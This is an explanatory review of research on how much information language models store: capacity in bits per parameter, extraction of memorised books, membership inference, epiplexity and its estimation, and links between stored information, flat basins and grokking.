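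The paper's example is the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" followed by the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. Recording 31 random digits would take 103 bits, but a capable model might need almost none to encode this answer. The short code isn't evidence that the model stored the number, because the model may have calculated it. If the reference model can calculate it too, both codes are short and the unintended memorisation is close to zero. By contrast, any reference model that hasn't seen a particular random ten-digit phone number needs about 33 bits to encode it, so a model that can recite the number has memorised about 33 bits.

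### Capacity for random sequences

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true distribution, so the choice of reference is open to argument. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training on random sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities. Every sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and there is no general pattern to learn. Any reduction in the bits needed to encode the training sequences must therefore come from information the model stored during training.

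They trained each model for a million steps and varied the number of sequences. The total number of memorised bits rose with dataset size and then levelled off. They call this maximum the model's capacity, and it was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit precision, so doubling the bits used to store each parameter added only 9%. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 of these sequences. If it trains on 50,000, it can retain an average of at most 72 of the 704 bits in each.

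At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters has a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. Even if the model used its whole capacity for memorisation, it could have memorised at most a small part of its training data word for word.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) reproduced the result with a pretrained model of 2.2 million parameters. When they trained all its weights on random sequences, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences the model hadn't seen, and found less than 0.25 memorised bits per sequence.

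### Text, double descent and membership inference

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text, again in sequences of 64 tokens. Their main reference was a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset. Larger models memorised more. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, unintended memorisation fell and the model began to generalise.

The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. The size of the dataset here is its code length under the reference model. If the reference needs 200 bits per sequence, a model with a capacity of 3.6 million bits is full at 18,000 sequences. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store sequences one by one has to share information between them, and that this sharing is generalisation. The timing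 fits this explanation, but they didn't examine how the models stored information. They called the transition "grokking" in the 2025 abstract, but dropped the term, which usually refers to a change during training, from the 2026 abstract.

They also studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a text was in the training set. A simple attack answers yes if the model's loss on the text is low. They fitted its success with

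F1 = ½[1 + c₁σ(c₂(r + c₃))],

where r compares the size of the dataset with the model's capacity, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the three constants come from experiments on small models. The F1 score combines the rates of missed members and false alarms. It is 1 for a perfect attack, and guessing gets 0.5.

They tested the formula on GPT-2 models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For the larger model trained on 171 million sequences, the predicted and measured scores were both about 0.55. The formula was less accurate in the middle of the curve, where it predicted 0.75 and the measured score was 0.71.

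Those 171 million sequences amount to 7 tokens per parameter, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model above was trained on 1,875. The formula therefore predicts that this attack would do no better than guessing on an average text from such a model's training data. The formula doesn't cover texts that appear many times in that data.

### Synthetic facts

People usually want a model to remember facts in a form it can use, which random tokens don't test. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each person has a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, written out in ordinary sentences. The attributes other than the name contain 47.6 bits per person.

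To measure what a model has learned, they count only the loss on the tokens that state the facts, because predicting "was born on" requires no knowledge of the person. With losses in bits, the number of bits per parameter is

N [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (47.6 − attribute loss)] / P,

where N is the number of people, N₀ is the 160 million possible names and P is the number of parameters. A perfect model still has a name loss of log₂ N, since it can't know which person comes next. For a million people, it would hold 7.3 bits per name and 47.6 bits of attributes, or 55 million bits in total.

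GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter when they were trained on each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit. An exposure needn't repeat the same wording, and rewriting the biographies many times didn't reduce the capacity. After further training, the models could also answer questions about the facts, so they had stored more than strings of words. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

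Junk data in the training set can greatly reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures to it as they did without the junk. When a special token was added to the start of every useful text, they stored half as much. In real training data, web domain names could serve the same purpose by helping a model identify useful sources.

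Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, used simpler facts, such as "Paris, capital of, France", with the last item chosen at random. For each dataset, they searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could recall every fact, allowing up to 40,000 exposures and tuning the training settings extensively. The necessary width grew only logarithmically as the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920. This looked like a large improvement, because earlier experiments had suggested that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts.

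The improvement depends on which parameters are counted. The largest dataset contains about 700,000 bits. The model that memorised it had a width of 19, with 4,617 parameters in its main layers and an embedding table of 19 numbers for each of the 16,640 entities. The table held 99% of the model's parameters. Counting only the main layers gives 152 bits per parameter, while including the table gives 2.2. With the table included, the figure was between 2.04 and 2.19 for all datasets of 1,560 facts or more, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

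### Why the figures differ

Measurements outside language modelling have given lower values. In *Local Redundancy*, Cheng (2026) found that a time-series model trained on random numbers stored 1.7 bits per parameter, and a vision model trained on synthetic images with random labels stored 1.0. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels.

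| Work | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit and 32-bit training | 3.51 and 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, small adapters only | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
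| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Cheng | Random time series | 1.7 |
| Cheng | Random image labels | 1.0 |

Training time explains part of the spread. The model that reached 3.95 bits in Tan and colleagues' experiment had stored 3.04 after 16,000 steps and 3.62 after 64,000. At 256,000 steps, doubling the training time still added a few per cent. Basareh and colleagues raise a related objection to Morris and colleagues' method. With a fixed number of steps, a model trains on each example fewer times as the dataset grows, so the plateau may partly reflect insufficient training.

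Measured capacity also depends on the standard of success, because a model that has to recall everything stores less than one that is overloaded and retains parts of many examples. Tan and colleagues trained adapters with 550,000 parameters for Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model. An adapter trained on 800 random sequences stored 98% of their information, or 1.0 bit per parameter. One trained on 3,200 sequences stored only 54%, but that came to 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall, while Morris and colleagues used the highest total stored at any dataset size.

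How much weights can store also depends on where they are in the model. The adapters in these experiments use LoRA, which freezes a model and trains thin matrices added to it. On the 2.2-million-parameter model, adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with no MLP layers still reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, but after 100 exposures they stored much less than models with MLP layers. Attention layers may therefore take longer to store information, which would fit with the attention adapters still improving faster than most when training ended.

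A larger adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's outputs were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding a single trainable number that multiplied the outputs raised the figure to 3.23 bits per parameter.

All these results are far below the 16 bits available in each weight. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models to 8 bits per weight without losing any knowledge, but at 4 bits the capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. A measured capacity is therefore the most that was stored using a particular training procedure. Other procedures might store more, up to the limit set by the precision. Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts. For a million yes-or-no facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, this would mean about a thousand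 parameters with a thousand bits in each, which is more than any ordinary number format allows.

The training method affects how much of its capacity a model uses. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning, where it learned from correct answers, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning where it learned from rewards for answers the model generated itself. At the same accuracy, the supervised adapter stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. When the researchers planted random two-digit secrets in the answers, the supervised adapter stored 92% of the secrets' bits. The GRPO adapter stored none, because the model rarely generated a secret and so was rarely rewarded for one.

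### Whole books in the weights

A model that stores an average of 0.002 bits per token can still store some texts in full. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books used to train Meta's Llama models. They chose half the books at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

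The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every 10 characters through the book. A continuation counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, because a model that gives each correct token a probability of 80% produces all 50 with a probability of about 0.001%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

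The method extracted about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages from Llama 3.1 70B. Coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, but 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for that book and, for comparison, *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
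| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't determine whether a model memorises it. Model size alone doesn't determine this either. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size but come from other developers. It isn't known whether those two were trained on Books3.

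Cooper and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B generate all of *Harry Potter*. They started it with "Mr. and Mrs. D", searched for high-probability continuations, and fed the model's own output back to it. Beyond that, they only inserted the next chapter heading when the model would otherwise have stopped. The output matched the 304-page book almost exactly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

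Storing the book would take up roughly a millionth of the model's capacity. The book has about 100,000 tokens, so if a reference model needs 3 bits for each, storing it takes 300,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B has a capacity of 252 billion bits. By the same estimate, 200,000 books of this length would need about a quarter of that capacity. The capacity limit therefore can't explain why the model memorised so few of the books, although the model also had trillions of other tokens to learn from.

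The coverage figures are probably too low, partly because longer prompts reveal more. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Exact matching also misses small variations. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation of a passage with a probability of 14.3%, and a version with an ellipsis in place of the final full stop with a probability of 14.8%.

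### Whether reproducing a text proves memorisation

Morris and colleagues object to defining memorisation as extraction, because a suitable prompt can make a language model output almost any string, and because a model can also produce a text by generalising, as in the 2¹⁰⁰ example. In their experiments with web text, the share of training passages they could extract fell as the dataset grew, until it was the same as for passages the model had never seen. They concluded that with enough training data and no duplicates, all successful extraction was due to generalisation.

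Cooper and colleagues argue that a long, distinctive passage that a model outputs can come only from its weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) agrees, quoting the view that extraction "is a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause."

Their strongest evidence comes from books that the models couldn't have memorised. They ran the same test with Llama models on four books published in 2025, after training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. In one novel, none of about 62,000 continuations had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, even with longer prompts. They also tested Phi 4, whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It reproduced only widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

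These controls allow a rough estimate of unintended memorisation. A continuation at the 0.1% threshold has a code length of 10 bits, whereas every continuation in the unseen novel had a code length of at least 50. If the unseen novel is a fair guide to code lengths under a reference model, a passage that just passes the test contains at least 40 bits of unintended memorisation.

The objection about prompts barely applies to *Harry Potter*. The opening prompt was six tokens long, not counting a start-of-text marker. Each token is one of about 128,000, so the prompt can carry at most 102 bits, and the chapter headings add little. The remaining hundreds of thousands of bits must have come from the model.

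The two groups also studied different kinds of text. Morris and colleagues used short passages with duplicates removed, whereas famous books are quoted and copied across the web, which gives a model many more chances to learn them. Extraction can be good evidence that a model has memorised a distinctive passage, but it can be poor evidence when the passage is predictable. It doesn't show which copy the model learned from, as the results for Phi 4 demonstrate, and a failed extraction doesn't prove that the text is absent from the weights.

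### The choice of reference model

Unintended memorisation avoids some of these problems, but the amount measured depends on the reference model. Suppose a passage takes 150 bits to encode under the trained model, 180 under a reference of the same size and 140 under a larger one. The trained model has memorised 30 bits relative to the first reference and none relative to the second. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) points out that a saving over the reference can come from exposure to the passage, from better learning of reusable patterns, or from both. In the 2¹⁰⁰ example, if the trained model could multiply and the reference couldn't, the trained model would appear to have memorised about 100 bits.

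A reference model that has also seen the passage causes the opposite error, an underestimate of memorisation. If both models can recite a famous speech, the difference between their code lengths for it is close to zero, even though both have stored it.

Morris and colleagues measured memorisation of web text against two reference models. One was the same size as the model being measured, and the other was the model with the lowest loss on the evaluation text, which could be much larger. Against the second, measured memorisation first rose with dataset size, while the smaller model could still predict its few training examples better than the reference did. It then fell as the dataset grew further and the smaller model predicted the text less well than the reference.

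A score of zero doesn't mean that the weights hold nothing about a sequence, even with random tokens, where the right reference is known exactly. Before Tan and colleagues trained their adapters, the pretrained 2.2-million-parameter model needed 1,165 bits on average to encode a random sequence containing 704 bits of information, because it assigned higher probability to ordinary text. An adapter could therefore save an average of 461 bits per sequence before its score rose above zero.

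## Separating regularities from noise in what data can teach

Each random sequence that Morris and colleagues used to measure capacity has 704 bits of entropy, and a paragraph of English might have the same amount. Training on the paragraph can help a model predict other English text, while training on the random sequence doesn't help it predict any other sequence. Entropy doesn't distinguish the two because it measures only how unpredictable the data are.

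A two-part code splits the total. The first part is a program that describes a model H of the data x, and the second is the data in a code built from that model. The best model minimises the sum

L(H) − log₂ P(x|H).

In a two-part description of data, a recurring pattern takes fewer bits to describe once, in the program that forms the first part, while noise stays in the second part. Hinton and van Camp's message had this form, with the weights as the first part and the errors as the second. They wanted to minimise the total length, but the length of the first part also measures how much there is to learn.

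The ideal version is sophistication, which Koppel introduced in 1988. The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which x is a typical member. A random string is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a very short program can describe, so its sophistication is tiny. Sophistication can't be calculated in general because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem also implies that a given system of mathematics can't prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, which depends on the system. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, this constant is often no more than a few thousand bits, far less than large AI models store.

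Sophistication also ignores computing time. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, although it would take far too long to run. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, needs a network with tens of millions of weights. With unlimited time, everything the network learned could be computed from the rules, which fit into a few hundred bytes. Simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't help. A short general-purpose interpreter that stops when time runs out then counts as a good model of every string, and everything else moves into the second part of the description.

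### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* instead scores programs by how well they predict a random dataset X. A program P must be able to calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and to generate samples, within T steps. Among the programs that can, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of X is S_T(X) = |P*|, and its time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that still looks random to a learner with that much time.

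Suppose, for example, that only four programs can model a text of a million bits:

| What the program models | Program length | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all strings equally likely) | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Letter frequencies | 1,000 | 600,000 | 601,000 |
| Vocabulary and grammar | 50,000 | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| Vocabulary, grammar and plot | 120,000 | 200,000 | 320,000 |

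If the last program is too slow to run within the time limit, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 300,000 bits. With enough time to run it, the epiplexity rises to 120,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy falls to 200,000 bits.

For a million random bits, the first program is the best available, so the epiplexity is negligible and the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. For an endlessly repeated "01", both are negligible.

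A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell apart from random bits. With a 256-bit seed, a million bits of output have a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. But no efficient program can compress the output, because doing so would reveal that it wasn't random, so the best efficient model treats all strings as equally likely. The paper proves that such output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which modern cryptography also assumes.

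Under a similar assumption, it also proves that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This guarantees only very slow growth, so evidence that real data contain a lot of learnable structure has to come from measurements.

### Measuring the program from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers use trained networks instead. The size of the weight file would overestimate the program's length, because much of the file can be random starting values and unused precision.

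A common alternative is the prequential estimate, which takes the length of the prequential code (the sum of the losses during training) and subtracts what the data would cost under the final network:

S ≈ Σ_t (ℓ_t − ℓ_final),

where ℓ_t is the loss on batch t just before the network trains on it. The table gives invented losses, in bits per token, for five successive blocks of a million tokens.

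| Data | Loss in each block | Sum of losses | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 8, 5, 4, 3.5, 3 | 23.5 million bits | 8.5 million bits |
| Random tokens | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 55 million bits | 0 |
| One repeated phrase | 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 million bits | 0.1 million bits |

For the text, subtracting the final loss of 3 from each loss leaves 5 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 8.5. The random tokens have the highest total, but the text has by far the highest epiplexity. The method requires fresh data in every batch, because a network can lower its loss on repeated examples by memorising them.

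The subtraction is a heuristic. Both code lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible ones, so their difference could be too high or too low. A program of the estimated length also might not run within the time limit.

In the example, the program's 8.5 million bits and the remainder's 15 million add up to 23.5 million, exactly the sum of the losses. A very short program that starts with an untrained network and learns as it encodes the data would give the same total. The definition of epiplexity breaks ties in favour of the shorter program, so by this calculation alone the text would have almost no epiplexity. Showing that it has more requires a two-part code with a lower total.

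### Requential coding

Requential coding provides such a code by describing a network trained on samples that it generated itself. It involves a student, which is the network to be described, and a teacher, usually a similar network training on real data. At each step:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using a shared random seed.
2. The teacher selects one, by a rule that makes the selected batches follow the teacher's own distribution.
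3. The code records the number of the selected batch, which takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits.
4. The student trains on that batch.

Anyone with the seed and the recorded numbers can rebuild the student without the teacher or the real data. If the teacher assigns a batch eight times the probability that the student does, finding it takes roughly eight times as many candidates, which adds about 3 bits. If the two probabilities are the same, recording the choice takes almost no bits.

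The prequential estimate is approximately the code length that requential coding would give with a teacher that had already finished learning. In the text example, that teacher would be 5 bits per token ahead of the student in the first block. A teacher that trains alongside the student might stay only 0.5 bits ahead, for a total of about 2.5 million bits instead of 8.5 million. If the student still reached a loss of 3, the two-part total would be 17.5 million bits, which is shorter than the total for the program that learns as it goes.

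*From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that prequential estimates were typically several times larger than requential ones in its experiments. The two correlated well, especially among similar datasets, though this correlation isn't guaranteed. Requential coding took 2 to 10 times as long as prequential coding, so the paper recommends the prequential estimate for rough rankings.

*Requential Coding* tested the method on networks with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The codes used less than 4 bits per weight, while prequential codes without the subtraction were longer than the 32-bit weight files. Larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, across a hundredfold range in the number of weights. When training data grew in proportion to the number of weights, the bits per weight fell steadily. Generalisation bounds based on these codes therefore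 improved with scale, a trend that earlier work could only extrapolate from the prequential heuristic.

The code describes the student, which only approximates a normally trained network. The code's length never falls, even if the student later forgets something it learned. Finding the right candidates can take exponentially long, so researchers calculate the code's length without producing the code.

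### Structure from simple rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* trained transformers to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

- **Rule 15** produces periodic patterns. The networks quickly learned to predict them, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
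- **Rule 30** produces chaotic patterns. The networks made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero.
- **Rule 54** produces patterns that move and collide. The loss fell slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

All three generating programs are equally short, and the starting row fully determines the result. The differences come from how hard the result is to predict in limited time.

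A model can also need a longer program than the one that generated its data. In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Hiding cells adds almost nothing to the length of the generating program, but the network had to infer their contents from the parts of the result it had already seen. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, and the computation needed for training grew exponentially.

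The order of the data matters too. The researchers formatted chess games with the moves either before or after the final board. Shannon entropy is the same in both orders. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but inferring the moves from the board is hard. With enough computation, the board-first order had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity.

### Text, chess and images

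The same paper compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using networks of up to 160 million weights. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random to the networks, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels.

For larger datasets, the paper uses scaling laws, formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs. For a very large language model trained on u tokens, the fitted loss is 1.69 + (D₀/u)^β nats per token, with D₀ = 1.49 billion and β = 0.285. The area between this curve and the loss after D tokens is

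S ≈ [β/(1 − β)] D₀^β D^(1−β).

For a trillion tokens, this gives 62 billion nats, or about 90 billion bits, which is about 3% of the total information and 0.09 bits per token. Doubling the data would increase epiplexity by 64%. With the constants for 32 by 32 images, a trillion tokens have an epiplexity of only about 5 billion bits. These prequential estimates assume unlimited computation, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute values.

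### Performance on new kinds of data

A model that has learned more structure may be able to reuse some of it on other tasks. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* tested this by training its chess models further on two new tasks. The board-first model was significantly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. The paper also found that Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), an existing method of choosing training data, increased epiplexity as well as performance on new text, although it wasn't designed to increase epiplexity.

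In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) called the link "largely untested". They trained one model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. The correlation between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks was 0.88 (p = 0.05). This is suggestive, but there are only five data points, and the texts also differ in how closely they resemble the test questions.

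They then built EpiSelect, a method that favours the sources predicted to add the most epiplexity. A model with 1.3 billion weights averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tasks with EpiSelect, 42.8% with ADO and 42.2% with no selection. With 124 million weights, EpiSelect and ADO were nearly tied, at 39.5% and 39.4%.

Su and colleagues also rewarded a text generator for increasing the epiplexity of a second model's training data. The second model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But training on text from an unrewarded generator had already raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't come from maximising epiplexity.

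*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports a similar link for models trained first on the output of artificial programs and then on ordinary text. Models trained on program output with higher epiplexity tended to predict the text better (a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity, for which lower is better). The final loss on the programs' output had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.08). However, epiplexity distinguished broad types of program better than it ranked similar ones. In two of three searches for better programs, the final program had lower epiplexity than an earlier one, even though the model trained on its output predicted text better.

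### What the estimate depends on

The definition covers every program that runs within the time limit, but the experiments use only particular networks and training methods. A poor architecture or step size can make data look less learnable than they are. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* acknowledges these errors but describes them as unlikely to change the order of datasets when the gaps between them are large. Estimated epiplexity also depends on the format of the data, and it rose significantly when each token summarised a patch of an image instead of encoding a single pixel.

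More computation usually reveals more structure, but it can also reveal a simpler explanation. In an experiment with rule 54, networks that predicted the result directly had higher epiplexity as their computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, networks that wrote out intermediate steps gave a shorter two-part code, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. The researchers think these networks had probably learned the short rule itself. A lower epiplexity can therefore mean that a network has modelled the data better.

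Prior knowledge has a similar effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, points out that its value for simulated data can collapse if the learner is given the simulator's code. Epiplexity is therefore relative to a learner, just as unintended memorisation is relative to a reference model.

The length of a program also doesn't show what the program does. A list of capital cities and a method for adding numbers could both take up a thousand bits, but only the method would help with arithmetic. Similarly, the board-first model had absorbed more structure but was no better at solving the chess puzzles.

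## Whether the amount of information reveals what was learned

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave several research teams an informal argument linking the amount of information a network stores to the kind of solution it has learned. Their assignment was to make the argument precise enough to test and prove:

1. To reproduce its training data, a network must store the relevant information in its weights.
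2. If it compresses the data, it needs fewer weights to store them.
3. The other weights can then vary without raising the loss much, so the solution lies in a broad basin, a wide region of low loss.
4. Training finds broad basins more easily than narrow ones.
5. Training therefore favours compressed representations.

If the argument holds, a broad basin is a sign that the network has replaced a list of examples with general patterns.

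The first step holds for random labels, because a network can reproduce them only by storing them. The second step is weaker. One weight can hold many bits in its digits, so a compressed description might occupy a few very precise weights or many rough ones, and the number of free weights needn't match the number of bits saved. Measuring the basin's volume avoids this problem, but a broad basin then has a short description by definition, relative to a chosen prior. One of the teams proposed replacing the count of free weights with a KL divergence from a prior, then conceded that this made the argument nearly vacuous, because the prior determines which descriptions are short.

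### Broad basins in the XOR experiment

The same team tested the fourth step on XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. They trained small networks of different widths on the four possible inputs, with 150 runs from different random starting weights for each distribution they plotted. At the end of each run, they counted the flat directions, in which the loss had almost no curvature. The most common count was slightly below the maximum, although they had expected most runs to end in basins with the maximum. Those basins became rarer as the networks got wider.

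One possible explanation is that slightly narrower basins are far more numerous. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads because there are far more such sequences. The number of starting points that lead to a basin also depends on its walls, not just on how many directions are flat at the bottom. For example, if the loss is x² on a plane with coordinates x and y, the minima form only a line, but gradient descent reaches that line from every point on the plane.

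The experiment is a weak test of the whole argument. It counts directions without curvature as free, but a loss of w⁴ has no curvature at its minimum and still increases when w changes. The four training examples were also the only possible inputs, so the networks had no new inputs to generalise to.

### Discarded information and flat basins

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, proposed a more specific link, in which basins are flat because the network discards information that distinguishes its training inputs. Suppose a network with N weights and a single output fits k examples exactly under squared loss. Let g_i be the gradient of its output on example i with respect to the weights. The Hessian of the summed loss is

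H = 2 Σ g_i g_iᵀ,

so the number of flat directions is N − r, where r is the number of linearly independent gradients. Since r can't exceed k, a network with nine weights that fits the four XOR examples has at least five flat directions. It has more if some of the gradients are combinations of others.

For example, let f(x) = max(0, w₁x + w₂) + w₃, with weights (1, 0, 0). The gradient is (x, 1, 1) for positive inputs and (0, 0, 1) for negative ones. If the training inputs are −1, 1 and 2, the three gradients are independent and there are no flat directions. If the inputs are −2, −1 and 1, the first two gradients are the same, because the network does not distinguish between those inputs and outputs zero for both. This leaves one flat direction. Changing the weights to (1.1, −0.1, 0), for instance, does not change any of the three outputs.

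Spencer Becker-Kahn objected that this calculation applies to almost any smooth function, not just neural networks. It also requires more weights than training outputs, but many networks have far more training examples than weights. The count can also be wrong when the gradients aren't independent, as it is for a loss of w⁴. Becker-Kahn also warned that if "losing information" just means that the output stays constant in some directions, the claim is nearly circular.

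Hebbar's early results are evidence against the idea that training tends to find such basins. In networks with about 20 weights and four examples, neither the dimension of the solution set nor the complexity of the circuit was a good predictor of which solution training would find. As networks gained surplus weights, they became less likely to reach a solution with extra flat directions, even though their behaviour on new inputs became more consistent between runs. Hebbar later stopped believing that the exact claim is relevant to practical networks, and thought that a version using something like the determinant of the Hessian instead of its rank might be salvageable, but of doubtful value.

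Another team from the sprint asked whether information measures could show that two networks compute something in the same way. They trained networks on five-bit inputs to return either the first bit or a random bit fixed in advance for each input. There are 32 inputs, so a lookup table for the random function takes 32 bits, while choosing which of five bits to copy takes only 2.3. The team expected networks trained on the random function to resemble one another more, because they thought there were fewer ways to build a lookup table than to copy a bit. The comparisons between networks showed no clear pattern, though networks that copied a bit seemed able to discard more of the input. The experiment couldn't show whether the weights stored less for the simple function, because the team measured mutual information between activations.

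### Complexity during grokking

Grokking allows a sharper test, because a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a general rule. The standard tasks use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 = 17 modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that the complexity of memorising grows with the training set, while the complexity of the rule stays constant. There are 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. Storing the answers to a fifth of them takes about 17,400 bits, and storing two-fifths takes twice as many, but the rule is the same in both cases.

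In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tracked the complexity of small transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest file that could store the weights without changing the training loss by more than 1. They approximated weight matrices with lower-rank ones, rounded the numbers, and ran the result through bzip2, a standard compression program.

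The networks were regularised with weight decay, noise in the weights and a penalty on the effective rank of the weight matrices. Over six runs per task, complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised.

The pattern depends on the method of compression. With bzip2 alone, file size barely changed during training. Rounding without the low-rank step gave files about twice as large, and they didn't show the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. The penalty on effective rank probably contributed to the fall, since the compression exploits low rank, but it doesn't explain why complexity rose first. A tolerance of 1 is also large, given that guessing gives a loss of only 4.7, although the pattern held at other tolerances. Even the smallest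 files were too large to give a non-vacuous generalisation bound.

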